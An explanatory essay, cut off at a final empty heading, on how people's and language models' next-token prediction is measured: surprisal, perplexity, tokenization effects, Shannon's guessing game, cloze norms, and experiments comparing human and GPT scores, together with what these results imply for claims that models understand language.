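# What human next-token prediction experiments reveal about claims that language models understand

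## What do next-token prediction experiments measure?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the ways a text could continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models. In the first stage of training, the model works through an enormous amount of text, repeatedly predicting the next small piece, comparing its prediction with what the author wrote, and adjusting. Researchers have given people the same task by showing volunteers unfinished passages and asking what comes next, then comparing their scores with those of language models. The results have become evidence in the debate about whether the models understand language.

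That argument involves two opposing inferences. One is that a system that only predicts words cannot understand them. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025), for example, offers a "semi-formal proof" that language models do not really understand the meaning of their own dialogues, however fluent these are. The other is that a system that predicts words better than people do must understand them. Its factual premise comes from experiments such as those in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), which found that even small models predict the next token better than people do.

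To judge either inference, one has to know what a prediction score measures, and what "understand" means in the conclusion.

### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read and predict text in units called tokens. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these units. A common word is usually one token, including the space before it, while a rare name may be split into several. Shlegeris and colleagues found that about 62% of tokens in a sample of web text were complete words by a fairly strict test. The rest included word fragments and punctuation.

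The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, which held around 50,000 tokens for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. *gpt oss*, OpenAI's documentation of a later family of models, reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Both tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which turns frequent sequences of characters into single tokens.

Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every token in that vocabulary, given the text so far. After "She poured the coffee into the", a model might give 0.4 to " mug", 0.3 to " cup", 0.05 to " sink" and tiny amounts to tens of thousands of others, all adding up to 1. The experimenter then records the probability the model gave to the token the author actually wrote. At the next position, the model again gets the author's text, even if it gave a different token the highest probability. Scoring therefore doesn't require generating text, in which a program picks a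 token from the distribution, appends it and continues from there.

### Surprisal, loss and perplexity

These experiments score predictions by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, a token with probability 1/2 has one bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 has ten. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains surprisal as the smallest number of bits that can encode the token for a recipient who has the same predictor, so good predictors are also good compressors.

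Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 to four successive tokens in a passage. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which add up to 9. Loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average surprisal per token, here 9/4 = 2.25 bits. Perplexity converts this loss into the equivalent number of equally likely options. Here it is 2 to the power of 2.25, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 4.8 equally likely tokens.

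Averaging the four probabilities directly would have given 0.25, equivalent to choosing among only four equally likely options. Averaging their logarithms gives a larger number of options because a low probability on the right token adds more to the penalty than a high one takes away. The penalty is infinite if a token given zero probability then occurs, so a predictor should give every possible token at least a small probability.

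The same arithmetic penalizes overconfidence. If only two words are possible at some position and each appears half the time, a predictor that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of one bit, while a predictor that gives 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other has an average loss of about 1.74 bits. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, call log loss a strictly proper score, which means that the true distribution gets a better expected score than any other prediction. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because writers often could have continued in more than one way.

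Many machine-learning papers use natural logarithms and give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the loss in the example is 1.56 nats. The perplexity is 4.8 either way.

### Top-1 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is a simpler score that ignores the probabilities. It is the share of positions at which the predictor's first choice is the token that came next. It suits experiments on people, who can easily name one word but cannot write out 50,000 probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues measured it directly, but they had to estimate human perplexity indirectly because they considered it infeasible for participants to give the full distribution.

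Top-1 accuracy is convenient, but it ignores how much probability a predictor assigns to its top choice. If two predictors both rank the right token first, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.4, their accuracy is identical, but their surprisals are 0.15 bits and 1.32 bits. If those probabilities held for every token in a text, the perplexities would be 1.1 and 2.5.

Accuracy and loss can rank predictors in opposite orders. Suppose two predictors are tested at ten positions. An overconfident predictor always gives its top choice a probability of 0.99. It is right at six positions, but at the other four it gives the correct token only 0.001. A cautious predictor is right at five positions, where it gives the correct token 0.5, and it gives the correct token 0.25 at the other five. The overconfident predictor has better accuracy, 60% against 50%, but much worse loss, about 4.0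 bits per token against 1.5. This matters for comparisons with people because someone may be good at picking the likeliest word but poor at judging how likely it is, and only the loss would reflect the second weakness.

### Why losses compare only on the same text

Some texts are harder to predict than others. Greene ran models from the Qwen3 family over several texts and measured the bits needed per byte, the unit in which computers store text (a plain English letter takes one). The 14-billion-parameter model needed 0.60 bits per byte for English news articles from 2026 and 1.87 for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. The 0.6-billion-parameter model needed 0.80 for the news. The large model predicted each text better than the small one did, but comparing the small model's score on the news with the large model's score on Joyce would suggest the opposite.

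A usable comparison tests every predictor on the same text, preferably one that the model did not see in training, since a memorised passage is easy to predict. For that reason, Greene chose news articles that appeared a year after the models' release. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes how OpenAI likewise used one fixed held-out dataset when it published the losses of 13 of its models. The dataset came from OpenAI's own codebase, so these losses cannot be compared with losses on web pages or novels.

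Even on the same text, losses per token are misleading when the tokens differ in size, because short tokens are easier to predict. After "refriger", for example, the fragment "ator" is close to certain, and each such easy prediction lowers the average loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo illustrate this with models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. The loss of such a model is the logarithm of its vocabulary size, which is 15.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 17.6 for one of 201,088. The model with the smaller vocabulary looks better, although neither has learned anything.

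Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use perplexity as a common measure for their models. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, replied that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. He argued that comparing the models by perplexity per token would therefore make Anthropic's look more advanced than they are.

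The usual repair is to divide by something that belongs to the text itself, such as its characters:

bits per character = bits per token ÷ characters per token

A model with a loss of 3 bits per token, whose tokens average 4 characters, has a loss of 0.75 bits per character. It predicts the text better than a model with a loss of 2.4 bits per token whose tokens average 3 characters, because the second model's loss is 0.8 bits per character. Dividing a loss in nats by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits, as in the formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026). Bits per byte and bits per character are equal for unaccented English text but differ in other scripts. *Apples to Apples* (2026) notes that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes.

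Scoring in bits per character or bits per byte is a good but incomplete repair, because these units measure the tokenizer and the model together. A tokenizer's vocabulary already reflects which sequences are common, and this gives a model an advantage before any training. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens each and found that the untrained models using them differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text. The units are acceptable for comparing how well two systems predict a text, but a claim that one network learned more from its training than the other would need further evidence.

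Top-1 accuracy has the same weakness, and no equally simple conversion exists for it. Guessing the rest of a half-finished word is easier than guessing a whole one, so two accuracies are comparable only if both predictors guessed the same units at the same positions in the text.

### Base models and post-training

The loss that AI companies report describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which developers train it on a very large body of text solely to lower its loss. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may produce more questions, because some text consists of lists of questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), developers train the model further on curated instructions with suitable responses, then use reinforcement learning to steer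 it towards outputs that human raters prefer. Both steps change the weights (the numbers inside the network) set in pretraining, so an assistant's probabilities are no longer estimates of how an ordinary web page would continue.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining loss therefore leaves out much of what people mean when they ask whether Claude or ChatGPT understands them. The phrase "only predicts words" fairly describes the base model's training, but it similarly leaves out the later training. Lin accepts that today's models are, mechanically, next-token predictors, but considers "just next-token predictors" a misconception when people offer it as a complete account of the finished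 system.

### Three senses of "understand"

People who disagree about whether models understand are often asking different questions.

The easiest claim to test is that a system comprehends a text, meaning that it grasps what the text says. Teachers test pupils for this by looking for correct answers, inferences or actions that depend on the text. Lin calls something close to comprehension functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. Comprehension comes in degrees, and fluency is a poor measure of it. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) separates formal competence, the mastery of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world. Early models such as GPT-2 had a great deal of formal competence but struggled with functional competence.

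Another question is whether the system has a world model, an internal representation of the state of the things a text describes, which it uses to work out what can follow. If a character in a story puts her keys in a drawer and later moves them to her coat, a reader with a world model keeps track of where the keys are. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) call this state-of-the-world understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. On their account, a model that has it can complete a sentence about Michael Jordan with "basketball player" because it has linked the person to the sport internally, not merely because those words are likely to come next.

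In principle, a system could pass a behavioural test of comprehension without having a world model. Beckmann and Queloz recall Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which imitates intelligence by looking up every reply in a vast memorised table. No real system could store such a table, but smaller shortcuts of the same kind are possible, so evidence for a world model has to include evidence about what happens inside the system. Some of those who deny that models understand also treat understanding as dependent on internal features, which researchers can look for. *Large Language Models Understanding* holds that understanding language requires understanding the world, which in turn apparently requires abstract representations of concepts and their relations, in a brain or in a network.

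The remaining sense of "understanding" is a conscious or grounded grasp of meaning. A conscious grasp includes some experience of understanding, while a grounded one connects words to things through perception and action, as "hot" is connected for anyone who has touched a stove. The two need not go together, but both require more than correct answers or an accurate internal record. Lin holds that current models have functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the human-like, experiential kind.

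Prediction scores bear only indirectly on comprehension and world models. Some tokens are hard to predict without following the story, others follow from grammar or habit, and the loss averages over all of them. The scores do not test conscious or grounded understanding at all, because loss and accuracy depend only on the probabilities a predictor assigned and the tokens that actually came next. A conscious reader and an unconscious machine that assigned the same probabilities would get the same score. No one doubts that the volunteers in these experiments understand what they read, but that confidence doesn't come from their skill at guessing the next word.

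## How well can people guess what comes next?

People cannot write out a full set of probabilities for what comes next, so researchers have to infer their expectations from tasks such as guessing again after a wrong answer, placing a bet or supplying one word. The earliest of these experiments used letters because a person can work through the whole alphabet but not the whole dictionary.

### Shannon's guessing game

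In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out to measure the entropy of English. The entropy of a language is the loss a perfect predictor would have, which is the uncertainty that remains after making the best possible use of the text so far. No one knows the true probabilities of English, so Shannon decided to use a fluent speaker, who has learned a lot about them without being able to state them.

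Shannon reduced the text to 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. The subject read a passage up to some point and guessed the next symbol until they got it right. Shannon recorded the number of guesses for each symbol. One passage began "There is no reverse on a motorcycle". The subject needed 15 guesses for the first "r" of "reverse" and 17 for the "v", but got the next three letters on the first try. Over the passage's 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times, and only 8 symbols took more than five guesses.

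The list of guess numbers contains all the information in the passage. To show this, Shannon imagined an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given the list 1, 1, 1, 5, the twin could recover the text by writing their first guess for each of the first three symbols and their fifth guess for the fourth. The list is therefore a code for the passage, so Shannon could use its statistics to set limits on the entropy of English.

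Call the share of symbols that the subject gets on the first guess q₁, the share on the second guess q₂, and so on. The entropy then lies between two sums, each taken over the guess number i:

upper bound = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

lower bound = Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

Suppose the subject gets 80% of symbols on the first guess, 10% on the second and 10% on the third. The upper bound is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.92 bits per symbol. In the lower bound, the first term is zero because log₂ 1 is zero, and the second is zero because q₂ and q₃ are both 0.1. That leaves the third term, 3 × 0.1 × 1.585, so the lower bound is 0.48 bits per symbol.

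The two bounds differ because guess numbers show the order of someone's expectations but not their strength. The results in the example could come from a text in which every symbol had one candidate with an 80% chance and two with a 10% chance each, and the entropy would then be 0.92 bits. They could also come from a text in which 70% of symbols were certain and the other 30% were three-way ties. The first, second and third guesses would each be right for a third of the ties, which again gives 80%, 10% and 10%, but the entropy would be only 0.48 bits. The data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney notes that real text fits neither extreme. The first letter of a word, for instance, is harder to guess than the later ones.

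Shannon's main experiment used 100 extracts from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. A guesser who knew nothing about English would face an uncertainty of log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per symbol. Shannon calculated lower and upper bounds of 3.19 and 4.03 bits from the frequencies of single letters alone. When the subject could see about 100 symbols of earlier text, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the bounds fell to 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

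The upper bound holds however badly the subject guesses, since bad guessing only raises it. The lower bound is less certain, because Shannon proved it for an ideal predictor and relied on rough calculations to argue that it also held for a human one. The data were also noisy, with 100 observations for each length of context. The first guess was right 58 times with five symbols known, 48 times with six and 66 times with seven, although an extra symbol of context cannot make English harder to predict.

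### Betting on the next letter

Thomas Cover and Roger King avoided the gap between the bounds in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978) by having subjects bet on the next symbol. A bettor divides their money among the 27 symbols, loses what they put on the wrong ones and receives 27 times the stake on the right one. Spreading the money evenly breaks even, while putting half of it on the right symbol turns $1 into $13.50. The most profitable strategy in the long run is to bet on each symbol in proportion to how probable one thinks it is, so the stakes reveal how confident the bettor is in each symbol.

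Tune (2013), in *Information Theory*, gives the rule for converting winnings over n symbols into bits:

bits per symbol = log₂ 27 − (1/n) × log₂ (final money ÷ starting money)

A bettor who always has half the money on the right symbol scores 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit, the surprisal of an event with a probability of one half. This score is therefore the same kind of loss that researchers compute for language models, except that the bettor expresses probabilities as stakes.

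*Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that twelve people who bet on 75 symbols from the Jefferson biography scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits. Two others, who bet on passages from a psychology book, scored 1.26 and 1.30 bits.

Tune quotes a figure of 1.34 bits for the Jefferson text, which is much closer to the best of the twelve bettors' scores than to a typical one. Cover and King obtained it by averaging the bettors' winnings before converting them to bits. Winnings multiply with every symbol, so after 75 symbols a bettor who scores 1.29 bits has about 60 trillion times as much money as one who scores 1.90. The average is then almost entirely the leader's money divided by twelve, and dividing by twelve adds only (log₂ 12)/75, or about 0.05 bits per symbol, to the leader's 1.29. The range of 1.25 to 1.35 bits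 that the information theorist Kontoyiannis gives for the study also leaves out the weaker bettors.

Betting gives more information than guessing but takes much more work. When Ren and colleagues tried it with online participants, most abandoned the task. Mahoney also calls the method tedious and says people misjudge probabilities when they have to state them.

### Shannon's game with hundreds of players

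Ren and colleagues therefore returned to Shannon's game, which they report had been tested on only one person, his wife. They recruited 683 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and collected 172,954 predictions. Each prediction was a series of guesses ending in the right symbol. The text was 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Players began at the start of a sentence and had as many guesses as it had characters, so most ran out of guesses before the end.

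The share of correct first guesses rose from below 20% with no context to nearly 80% with 100 characters, about the same as for Shannon's subject. The upper bound for all players, extrapolated to unlimited context, was about 1.4 bits per character. It fell to 1.22 bits when Ren and colleagues kept only the 1,000 sessions in which players needed the fewest guesses, and they gave this lower figure as their estimate for English.

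Shannon's small sample may explain part of the difference from his estimate of 1.3 bits. Ren and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of their sessions and found that the estimate averaged 1.34 bits for subsets of 100 sessions and 1.41 for subsets of 1,000. Small samples tend to give lower estimates because they often miss the rare symbols that take twenty guesses. Estimates from the 100-session subsets also varied widely, with 90% between 1.12 and 1.47 bits. Shannon could therefore plausibly have gotten 1.3 bits even if his players were no better than the online players.

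The choice of which sessions to keep has a larger effect. Dropping the weakest is reasonable if the aim is to measure English, because a bored player's mistakes are not evidence that the language is unpredictable, but it is hard to decide where to stop. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) ran the game with 184 volunteers and first removed 30 sessions with suspiciously good results. The upper bound from the rest was 1.83 bits. Without the worst half of the sessions it was 1.38, and without the worst 65%, the cut they chose, it was 1.20. Keeping only the best tenth would have given 0.33. Beyond some point, stricter cuts mostly select players who were lucky or had easy sentences. Some may also have cheated, since participants told the researchers that they could find the full sentences online.

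Results also vary with the reader and the book. In a 1998 experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, eight people played the game with passages from four books, and their guesses gave upper bounds from 1.62 to 3.00 bits.

Estimates of 1.2 or 1.3 bits may well be sound limits on the entropy of English, which these researchers wanted to measure. But they overstate human ability, because they come mostly from the best performers. The crowd's 1.4 bits is probably a fairer figure for ordinary readers of English, although it tends to understate their ability. The upper bound treats every first guess as equally confident, and players had no way to show which guesses they were sure of.

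### From letters to words

Guessing 80% of letters correctly is easier than it sounds, because many letters come in the middle of a word that the reader has already recognised. Shannon put the average English word at 4.5 letters, or 5.5 symbols with the space. At 1.3 bits per symbol, a word carries about 7 bits, equivalent to choosing among roughly 140 equally likely words.

Psychologists usually measure the prediction of whole words with the cloze task, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. Each participant fills in a missing word, now usually the next word of an unfinished sentence. A word's cloze probability is the share of participants who supply it.

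In *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts* (2020), Peelle, Miller and colleagues asked 303 people to supply the missing last word of sentences, and collected at least 100 answers for each sentence. After "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94% wrote "sour". After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43% wrote "hive", 19% wrote "swarm", 9% wrote "bee", and the rest gave one of eight other words. The researchers used some judgement in scoring, such as correcting "deet" to "deer" in a sentence about a hunter and antlers, and counting "beehive" and "bee hive" as one answer.

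The sentences were written to range from predictable to unpredictable, so they are useful for choosing experimental materials but cannot show how predictable ordinary prose is. The same is true of the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* (2026), which contains 619 German sentences. On average, the most common answer made up 46% of the responses to each sentence.

*The Provo Corpus* (Luke and Christianson, 2017) collected people's guesses about the next word in ordinary prose. It used 55 passages of about 50 words each from news articles, popular science magazines and fiction. Students at Brigham Young University saw the first word of a passage and typed their guess at the second, then saw the first two words and guessed the third, and so on to the end. Of the 478 people who took part, the researchers kept the answers of 470. Each word received about 40 answers. The passages contain 2,689 words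 by Luke and Christianson's count and 2,746 by Nair and Oh's in *Clozing the Gap* (2026).

The table gives the results that *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* (Luke and Christianson, 2016) reported from these answers. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and function words are words such as "the", "of" and "she".

| Type of word | Average share of people who guessed it | How often it was the most common answer | How often more than two-thirds guessed it |
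|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 17% | 26% | 8% |
| Verbs | 16% | 28% | 5% |
| Adjectives | 7% | 9% | 2% |
| Adverbs | 13% | 19% | 4% |
| All content words | 13% | 21% | 5% |
| All function words | 30% | 40% | 19% |
| All words | 22% | 30% | 11% |

Each participant gave one answer per word, so the average share who guessed right, about 22%, is also a typical participant's top-1 accuracy. Taking the group's most popular answer raises accuracy to about 30%. A majority of participants guessed the right word for only about one in twenty content words, and for most content words and most function words, some other guess was more popular than the author's word. These accuracies are for whole words, so they are not comparable with people's scores on tokens.

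Many of the wrong answers were close. One passage begins "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still", and the next word is "blocked". Only 7% of participants wrote "blocked", but 79% wrote a verb, and the most popular answers were "closed" and "covered". Across the corpus, when the author's word was a noun or a verb, about 72% of answers were the same part of speech. Top-1 accuracy counts these near misses as wrong. A score based on probabilities would give them some credit if the participants who wrote "closed" had also thought "blocked" fairly likely, but a single answer cannot show whether they had.

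### What cloze counts miss

Counting answers gives tolerable estimates for likely words but poor ones for unlikely words. If each of 40 participants has a 10% chance of producing a certain word, usually between one and eight of them will produce it, so its measured cloze probability could be anywhere from 2.5% to 20%. If a word's true probability is 0.1%, there is about a 96% chance (0.999^40) that none of the 40 will produce it, and with 100 participants the chance is still about 90%.

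A word that nobody produces has a cloze probability of zero and therefore an infinite surprisal, which is implausible. Researchers usually avoid this by smoothing, which sets aside some probability for words that did not come up. Nair and Oh add one to a word's count and, in their final version, 200 to the total number of answers. With 40 answers, a word that nobody gave then has a probability of 1/240, or a surprisal of 7.9 bits. It gets this value whether its true probability is one in a thousand (10 bits) or one in a million (20 bits). Smoothing also distorts high probabilities, as a word that all 40 people gave gets a probability of only 41/240, or 17%.

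More participants would help, but not enough. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, ask how much more predictable "banana" is than "cassowary" after "I purchased a". They estimate that reliably measuring the difference between two such unlikely words would take many millions of people. In the Provo data, few or none of the participants produced the author's word in many cases, so we can use the data to measure how often people guess right, but not their average surprisal.

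### Does an answer show what a person expects?

Even with unlimited participants, treating cloze probabilities as people's expectations would still require an assumption about how a person arrives at an answer, and psychologists disagree about how people do this.

On one view, which Nair and Oh take from Smith and Levy's *Cloze but no cigar* (2011), each answer is a random sample from the person's own probability distribution. Someone who gives "cup" a probability of 0.55 and "mug" 0.45 would write "cup" 55% of the time. With enough similar people, the counts would recover their probabilities, which need not match the ones in real text. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) reports Smith and Levy's finding that people favour common words and words related in meaning to what came before, compared with word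 statistics from a text collection.

Staub, Grant, Astheimer and Cohen proposed in 2015 that several candidate words become active at once and race to become the answer. Each word gathers support at its own rate, and the person produces whichever reaches a threshold first. The researchers had timed people's answers and found that people answered faster when the context narrowed the options more. This follows from the race model, whereas the sampling view by itself implies nothing about speed.

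If the race account is right, cloze probabilities can misrepresent expectations even in a very large sample. Suppose "cup" has a small but steady advantage over "mug". In a race with little randomness, "cup" would win nearly every time, and "mug" would look like a word that hardly anyone expected. A word could also win because it is easy to produce. Luke and Christianson found that people were more likely to guess a content word when it was short and common, and they point out that longer and rarer words can be harder to bring to mind. Their result is only weak evidence for a bias toward words that are easy to produce, because short and common words may actually be easier to predict.

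The instructions may also matter. Peelle and colleagues asked for the first word that came to mind, which encourages something like a race between words. The Provo participants had to type the word they thought would come next, and a careful participant might consider several words and choose the likeliest. If everyone did so, the counts would show how many people found each word likeliest, not how probable each person thought it was. A cloze probability of 50% could then mean either that everyone found two words about equally likely or that half the group was certain of one word and half of the other.

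This dispute affects top-1 accuracy less than surprisal, because we need an account of how people arrived at their answers to convert them into surprisals, but not to score their accuracy.

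## Do language models predict text better than people?

Language models predict ordinary web text better than people do, and even a fairly small model is enough. The size of the lead depends on the unit people have to guess and on whether the score counts right answers or uses probabilities. Before 2022, nobody seems to have tested people and modern models on the same web text, and some of the figures circulating at the time put people ahead.

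### Earlier estimates of human performance

In a 2020 presentation about GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, Steve Omohundro reported a perplexity of about 12 per word for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a 2017 study by Shen and colleagues, in which volunteers rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human") and did not predict any text. Shen and colleagues divided the number of sentences rated 3 by the number rated 0, fitted a cubic curve relating this score to the perplexity of the language models they had, and extended the curve far beyond those models to estimate human perplexity.

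The best of those models was a small network of a kind no longer used for this purpose, so the human value lay far outside the data. A cubic curve can go almost anywhere beyond the points it was fitted to. Even a perfect curve would have shown only how low a model's perplexity had to be before its sentences looked human. People write such sentences easily, but that doesn't mean they can guess the words in someone else's. The two perplexities also came from different collections of text, although Shlegeris and colleagues think this matters little because GPT-2 scores about the same on both.

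OpenAI reported a perplexity of about 1 to 2 for humans and 3.0 for GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a set of passages that each have one missing word to predict from the broader context. OpenAI cited no source for the human figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect that it was an educated guess based on how the dataset was made. LAMBADA's makers kept passages whose missing word people had been able to guess, so people were bound to do well on it. Doing well on these passages is weak evidence of how well people predict ordinary text, where many words are hard for everyone.

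In 1997, Owens and colleagues compared eight people with an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences. Shlegeris and colleagues report that the people filled in 26% of the missing words correctly. The participants could also see the words after the gap, which are not available to a next-token predictor.

### Fifty people and a podcast

The closest forerunner is a neuroscience study, *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). Goldstein, Zada and colleagues asked 50 people to type a guess for each of the 5,113 words in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast. Participants saw the correct word after each guess. The screen showed only the last ten words, though they had already read the earlier part of the story. GPT-2 predicted the same words with up to 1,024 tokens of context.

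On average, 28% of the participants guessed a given word. Someone who always guessed "the" would have been right 6% of the time. GPT-2's first choice was right for 36% of words. Shlegeris and colleagues cite the 28% as the accuracy of an ensemble of 50 people, but it is the average score of an individual. For the group, the relevant figure is how often its most common answer was right, which follows from the shares of words that Goldstein and colleagues report:

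| | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer right | 27.6% | 9.2% |
| Most common human answer wrong | 8.4% | 54.7% |

The top row sums to an accuracy of 36.8% for the group, and the left column sums to 36.0% for GPT-2. The difference is about 41 words out of 5,113, which could easily be luck. A typical participant scored eight percentage points below GPT-2, but the 50 participants together were about as accurate as the model. Pooling raised accuracy by a similar amount in the Provo experiment.

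GPT-2 also tended to give higher probabilities to words that more participants guessed, with a correlation of 0.79. The participants' most common guess matched GPT-2's top prediction for 49% of words.

Goldstein and colleagues also tested whether people predict words without being asked to. Nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain, listened to the same podcast with no other instructions. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers reflecting how it is used, and fitted a statistical model to estimate the activity at each electrode from those numbers. The model's estimates were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. The result held when the researchers removed the information carried by the preceding word, so lingering activity from hearing that word does not fully explain it.

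The words that GPT-2 got wrong were more informative. Before such a word began, the patients' brain activity reflected the word GPT-2 had predicted, and it reflected the word the speaker said only afterwards. The same held for the wrong guesses of the 50 participants. This is good evidence that listeners form expectations about particular words without being told to. It does not measure how accurate those expectations are, so we still depend on what people type or click to compare them with models.

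### The accuracy game

Shlegeris and colleagues built a website where players guessed their way through a randomly chosen passage from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. At each position, a player guessed the most likely next token, then saw the correct one and moved on to the next position. The 60 players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and members of a Facebook group, all paid $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses in total. Players could not enter line breaks and other invisible tokens, so the researchers excluded those positions.

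The players predicted the next token correctly 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even Ada, the smallest version of GPT-3, was more accurate than every player, with about 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). An earlier forum post about the same experiment, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, reported 49% for GPT-3. It is unclear why the figure changed, but both are far above 29%.

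The forum post also reports that a model with 125 million parameters beat all but one of the players. That player had made only 70 guesses. With so few, a person whose true accuracy is 30% will often score five or six percentage points higher or lower by chance, so the result is weak evidence that this player predicts better than the model.

Practice made little visible difference. Seven players guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took roughly five hours, and their accuracies ranged from 26% to 32%, around the average for everyone. Luck would account for most of that spread if all seven were equally good. These figures seem to be averages over all of a player's guesses, so a modest improvement towards the end might not show. But they are too low for any of the seven to have quickly reached anything like 56%.

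Many wrong guesses were close in meaning to the correct word, as also happens in cloze data. One reader who tried the game reported guessing "drive" when the word was "dedication" and "deserved" when it was "earned".

Some of the errors came from unfamiliarity with tokens rather than a poor grasp of language. Few people know how a tokenizer splits text, so a player could be sure that the next word was "refrigerator" and still miss the token "refriger". One reader complained of losing points by forgetting spaces and punctuation marks. Language models don't have this problem because they are trained only on tokenized text.

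The gap between people and models is smaller on tokens that are whole words, where a player needs to know little more than the word itself. Fabien Roger, who ran much of the analysis, added this check when reviewers asked for more, and concluded that tokenization was a big reason for the players' poor scores. The podcast result also suggests this. An individual guessing whole words in that experiment was eight points behind GPT-2, whereas the players in the token game were 27 points behind GPT-3. The texts and models were different, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but I would expect the second gap to be smaller if the players had guessed words.

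The models may also have seen some of the test passages in training, since OpenWebText overlaps with the data developers use. Roger looked into this too and judged that the overlap probably had only a small effect.

### Turning comparisons into probabilities

Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second experiment to estimate human perplexity. Asking people for the probability of the right token would have revealed the answer, so they showed people two tokens at a time and asked how likely each was compared with the other.

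Let y be the token that came next, and let h(y) be the probability a person would give it. Comparing y with another token x yields a ratio, r(x) = h(x) ÷ h(y). The person's probabilities add up to 1, so adding the ratios for every token in the vocabulary, including y itself, gives

Σ r(x) = Σ h(x) ÷ h(y) = 1 ÷ h(y)

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and someone thinks that one wrong token is twice as likely as the right one and the other is just as likely as the right one. Dividing each token's probability by the right token's gives 1 for the right token itself, and 2 and 1 for the others. These ratios add up to 4, so the person's probability for the right token is 1/4.

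With a real vocabulary this would take about 50,000 comparisons for every position in the text. Most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens, however, so the researchers used importance sampling, which estimates a sum from a small random sample by drawing the important terms more often and then correcting for having done so. They drew the rivals from GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of GPT-2. If this reference model gives x a probability of g(x), then x comes up in that share of the draws, and dividing its ratio by g(x) makes the correction:

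1 ÷ h(y) ≈ average of r(x) ÷ g(x)

Multiplying both sides by g(y), the model's own probability for the right token, turns this into a comparison between the person and the model:

g(y) ÷ h(y) ≈ average of r(x) × g(y) ÷ g(x)

Suppose the reference model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 and gives two sampled rivals 0.4 and 0.05. A person rates the first rival four times as likely as the right token and the second rival equally likely as the right token. The terms are 4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 1 and 1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05 = 2, and their average is 1.5. The person's implied probability for the right token is then 0.1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.067, and the person's loss on it exceeds the model's by log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits.

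The term for the first rival is 1 because the person and the model agree on how likely it is compared with the right token. Someone who agreed with the model about every token would always get 1 and have the same loss as the model. This makes the second formula less noisy than the first when people and the model have similar expectations. Averaging the differences over many positions and adding GPT-2 small's known loss gives an estimate of human loss, which can be converted to perplexity.

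The experiment had 54 participants. The analysis used 1,640 comparisons from the 19 people who finished a set of 40 questions and the 11 who finished a set of 80. No one answered enough questions about any one position for the researchers to estimate that person's probabilities, so they pooled the answers as if everyone had the same probabilities. The forum post calls this assumption dubious.

### Rewarding honest answers

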